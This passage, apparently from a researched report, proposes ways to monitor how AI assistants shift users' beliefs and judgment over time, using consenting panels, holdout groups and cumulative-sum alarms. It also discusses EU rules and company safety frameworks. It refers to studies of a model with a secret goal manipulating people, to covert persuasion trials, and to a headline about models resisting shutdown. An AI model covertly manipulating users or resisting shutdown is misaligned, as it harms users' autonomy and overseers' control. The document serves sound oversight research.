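Each measure is also narrower than its name suggests. Even the 8.8% comes from a model with a secret goal, so it doesn't measure how often an ordinary assistant manipulates people. The cards were also one-sided, so the studies compare the model with persuasive writing rather than with no persuasion. The cards about supplements were unusually convincing, which may be why the model looked weak on that subject.

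Results from one place or subject were a poor guide to results in others. Of 24 comparisons between India and the two Western countries, 22 showed a reliable difference. A company that tested its model only on British adults discussing politics would have learned little about its effect on Indian users choosing a supplement.

These tests measure how much an exposure shifts people's views, but not how often a subject comes up in daily life or how much of the change lasts. In the eight-week trial of covert persuasion, fewer than half the users ever heard a clearly one-sided argument, which is a good reason to measure exposure as well as persuasive power. Researchers can measure exposure and duration only among people using the assistant for their own purposes.

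### Following users after release

A monitoring system could begin with a panel of users who agree to take regular tests of their judgment and let researchers link the results to their conversation logs. Mitchell and colleagues likewise call for collecting conversations together with measurements of the people who have them. The tests would measure changes in judgment, and the logs would record each user's exposure to the assistant, such as which subjects the user raises, whether they draft an answer first and how often the assistant takes a side.

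People who agree to this will differ from those who refuse. The company can check how much by comparing the panel's conversations with anonymous totals for all users. If panel members discuss politics twice as often as everyone else, the researchers can give less weight to the members who discuss it often. They can't correct for differences that the logs don't record.

Every month or so, panel members would take a probe without using AI. The previous section described how to build these probes. For monitoring, they need to be brief enough that people will still be taking them after a year, so each person should answer only a few questions from a large pool.

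Members would also answer questions about their beliefs on perhaps 50 topics. The list has to be long because an assistant can lean in unintended directions, and the company can't know in advance which topics to watch. It should include some topics that users almost never discuss with the assistant. If opinions on those shift just as much, the cause is probably the news rather than the assistant. Researchers should track both the average and the spread of the answers.

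### Holdout groups

The company also needs a holdout group, a random set of users who keep the old version when everyone else gets an update. If the two groups then diverge, the update is the likely cause.

What a holdout can reveal depends on what the company compares.

| Comparison | Can reveal | Will miss |
|---|---|---|
| New version and the one before it | The effect of the latest update | Small effects that build up over several updates |
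| New version and a year-old version | The combined effect of a year's updates | Any drift that both versions cause |
| An assistant and no assistant | The effect of using AI at all | Which feature is responsible |

Suppose a company releases ten updates in a year, and each makes users 0.02 standard deviations more overconfident than the version before. Tests of each version against its predecessor would probably detect none of these changes, but the difference between the latest version and the year-old one would be 0.20 standard deviations. A company that runs only short holdouts could therefore approve all ten updates without detecting the larger cumulative change.

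Long holdouts have drawbacks. The older version will be less capable, keeping it running takes computing power, and it may have safety flaws that the newer one fixed. People who notice that they have the old version may switch to a competitor. A company could limit these problems by keeping the group small, applying urgent safety fixes to both versions and replacing the members each year.

Even a year-long holdout can't detect a loss of skill that every version causes equally. To detect that loss, the panel needs some members who go without AI, as in the deactivation experiments, or who are randomly assigned a way of using it.

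### An alarm for slow change

Researchers who test each week's results separately will usually miss a small, steady change and sometimes raise a false alarm. A cumulative-sum alarm, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for checking factory output, addresses this by adding up evidence over time.

Suppose the researchers compare the new version's users with the holdout group every week, and express the difference in standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of a chance difference). They subtract a small allowance, add the result to a running total, and never let the total fall below zero:

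new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + this week's difference − allowance)

The alarm goes off when the total reaches a threshold. The table uses invented differences in overconfidence, with an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5.

| Week | Difference | Minus the allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
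| 5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 5.2 (alarm) |

No single week's difference would reach the threshold for statistical significance, which is about 1.96. The alarm responds to the run of small differences in the same direction.

To watch for falls as well as rises, the researchers keep a second total with the signs reversed. Standard quality-control tables give the average wait before either total sets off the alarm:

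| True lasting difference, in standard errors | Average weeks until an alarm |
|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 465 |
| 0.25 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 38 |
| 1 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 4.0 |

A lasting difference of one standard error therefore takes about ten weeks to detect, and false alarms occur about once every nine years. Monitoring for change in only one direction would halve the number of false alarms. A simpler rule, which triggers an alarm when a single week differs by three standard errors, would take about 44 weeks to detect the same difference and would still give a false alarm about once every seven years.

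Drift usually grows gradually, which delays the alarm. If the difference increases by a tenth of a standard error each week, the total reaches 5 after about 15 weeks, ignoring random variation.

The size of one standard error depends on the size of the panel. If 2,000 people in each group answer a question each week, one standard error is about 0.03 standard deviations, close to the whole effect found in the covert persuasion trial. With 50 belief questions and each person answering ten, this would take 20,000 people a week, which is a lot for a university but not for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

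Watching 50 topics also multiplies the false alarms. If the topics vary independently, one will set off a false alarm about every nine weeks, and people will soon stop taking the alarms seriously. Raising the threshold from 5 to about 9 brings false alarms across all 50 topics back to roughly one in ten years, but a real difference of one standard error would take about 18 weeks to detect.

The tables also assume that each week's result is independent of the last and that the groups would be equal without drift. If the same people answer every week, one unusual sample can push the total up for months, so asking different members each week is better. If the groups differed by a quarter of a standard error at the start, false alarms would come every 139 weeks instead of every 465.

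Before drawing conclusions from an alarm, the researchers should repeat the question with panel members who haven't answered it recently, and check whether more people have been leaving one group than the other. If the difference is still there, they can return a random half of the new version's users to the old version. If the difference then fades among those people, that would suggest the update caused it, and how quickly it fades would give an estimate of retention.

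### What laws and company policies require

European law addresses manipulation more directly than drift. Akbulut and colleagues summarise Article 5 of the EU's AI Act as prohibiting subliminal techniques and exploiting people's vulnerabilities only where these cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A shift of a few hundredths of a standard deviation would rarely harm any one person significantly, even if it affected an entire electorate.

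The Act also places duties on companies that make the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission describes its code of practice as a voluntary tool that companies can use to show they comply. The experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* gives a deadline of 2 August 2027 for models released before 2 August 2025.

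The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that every company signing the code must assess. It defines this as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. This definition would clearly cover a company that secretly instructed its assistant to oppose a wealth tax. It probably doesn't cover an assistant that gradually makes accountants overconfident, since nobody planned that. A company could still identify such drift as an additional risk to society, and the chapter would then require the company to analyse it.

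Companies that sign must also monitor their models after release. They have to gather information about a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", and the "and/or" lets them concentrate on the model rather than its effects. The chapter's examples of suitable methods include collecting user feedback and supporting independent research into a model's effects. Elsewhere it suggests surveys of how models affect people, including vulnerable groups. A year-long panel study would fit these provisions very well, but a company could also follow them without measuring the same user twice. Relying on user feedback would be a problem because people tend to approve of risky conversations.

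The companies' own policies also focus on what a model can do. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), Google added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025 and developed tests with human participants. The April 2026 version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), addresses the risk that someone could misuse a highly manipulative model to cause large-scale harm.

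Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before its first release to outside users, and assesses later versions only if they are substantially more capable. It monitors models after release "as appropriate". If a model stays below the framework's danger levels, the company considers the risk acceptable. This process doesn't require anyone to follow users over time, and small unintended effects on ordinary users would probably never trigger it. The framework's April 2026 version added a lower level of risk to track for weapons, AI research and misalignment, but not for manipulation.

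In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* moved persuasion out of the company's main safety framework. The company would instead handle it through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Manipulation reappeared in May 2026 in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also serves as the company's public summary under the EU code. OpenAI still bases its management of its most serious risks on the Preparedness Framework. The newer document is designed to meet legal requirements, and the EU code doesn't require measuring users over time.

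Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties safeguards to dangerous capabilities. The May 2025 version, which Sharma and colleagues cite, set its thresholds for weapons and automated AI research and had none for persuasion. Their study of Claude conversations therefore went beyond what that version required. They leave user interviews, randomised trials and research on people's repeated sessions to future work.

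Rules can influence what companies study. OpenAI added manipulation to a public framework when it had to explain how it met the EU code. If the code called for evidence about the same users at two points in time, companies would have a similar reason to collect it.

### Privacy

The panel data would include members' political opinions and their private conversations. A leak would be very damaging, and the data would be valuable to anyone who wanted to learn how to persuade those people. Members' consent doesn't fully address these risks, because they also write about relatives, clients and colleagues who never consented.

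To reduce the privacy risk, a university could hold the test results while the company holds the logs, with neither able to see the other's records. The company could also turn each conversation into a few counts, such as whether it concerned taxes and whether the assistant took a side, and share only those. Asking people what they believe is also less intrusive than inferring it from their messages. Li and colleagues cite research in which language models guessed private attributes from ordinary text, so a company that analyzes messages could learn more than its users meant to reveal.

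Some conflict between privacy and measurement is unavoidable. Sharma and colleagues limited themselves to single conversations because of privacy restrictions, so their study can't detect drift. Deleting old conversations protects users but also destroys the record of how they used to write and what they used to ask. A modest panel of volunteers seems a better compromise than keeping everyone's conversations for years.

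### Experiments without consent

Holdout groups are experiments that most users will never have heard of, but companies already change their assistants for millions of people at a time without asking them. Releasing an update to everyone at once exposes more people to any harm than withholding it from a random group, and it makes the harm much harder to detect.

This defence works only when the company would have been willing to offer both versions anyway. It doesn't justify giving people a deliberately slanted assistant to see what happens. Akbulut and colleagues misled their participants about some things, including whether the charities they could donate to existed. But an ethics committee chaired by independent academics had approved the study, and the researchers afterwards showed participants a video explaining it and tested whether they had understood. Users who don't know they are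 in a study get none of these protections.

A fair arrangement would be to tell all users that versions may differ at random, let them opt out, and ask for explicit consent before testing them or linking their logs. The company should also decide in advance what result would end the comparison. Once a cumulative-sum alarm and the follow-up checks indicate that one version is harming people, it would be wrong to keep users on that version just to get a more precise estimate.

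Panel members who know about the study might behave differently, but this affects both groups, so it distorts the difference between them less than it distorts either group's behaviour.

### Companies grading themselves

Anthropic employees led the study of Claude, using Claude to rate the conversations, and Google DeepMind tested its own model. Both groups published results unfavorable to their companies and shared materials that others can use, including the instructions for rating conversations. But a company decides which studies to run, and it can stop studying a question when the results become awkward.

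OpenAI may have had good reasons for moving persuasion out of its main framework, but the change shows that a company that chooses which risks to test for can also drop one. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the decision. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe suggested that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a wider matter for society and regulators instead of a core risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update overall but criticised the end of required safety tests for fine-tuned models.

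The EU code provides part of a remedy. Companies that sign it must normally give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with fewer safeguards. They can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days. These provisions are stronger than most voluntary arrangements, but they give access only to models, and an evaluator could test a model for months without learning how its users had changed. Someone studying drift needs the panel's test results, the logs or counts derived from them, and a record of who received which version.

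Outside researchers should be able to choose some of the questions and see the results at the same time as the company does. The company should also publish its alarm thresholds before the data come in, because otherwise it could raise a threshold whenever the results came close to it.

### Deciding which changes are harmful

Suppose monitoring correctly finds that an assistant's users have become more favourable to a wealth tax than the holdout group. People will disagree about whether this is harm or education. Li and colleagues stress that advice is often supposed to change beliefs, so anyone who claims harm has to name the bad outcome and defend the standard they used to judge it bad.

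Hardly anyone would defend a change that made users more confident and less accurate. Changes in users' opinions are harder to judge, because a company that decided which opinions its users should hold would be doing what monitoring is meant to prevent.

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process from outcome. In their view, manipulation wrongs a person by getting around her ability to reason, whether or not she changes her mind. By that standard, reviewers of an alarm about the wealth tax would ask how fairly the assistant had argued, and whether it had pressed its view on people who hadn't asked for it, instead of debating the tax itself. Reviewers with different politics could agree on much of this, though they would still argue about which arguments are best.

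An assistant can have a troubling effect even if it deceives no one. If it leans slightly one way and talks to a hundred million people, it could make a country's opinions more alike. Whether that is acceptable is a political question that testing can't resolve. The public can debate it only if companies publish the shifts they find, including those they consider harmless.

A panel member could also review how her answers had changed over the year, along with the conversations that touched on each subject, and decide whether she stands by her new views. Her decision should carry a lot of weight on questions of values but is less reliable on questions of fact, since most of the Claude users who seemed to have adopted distorted beliefs continued to believe them.
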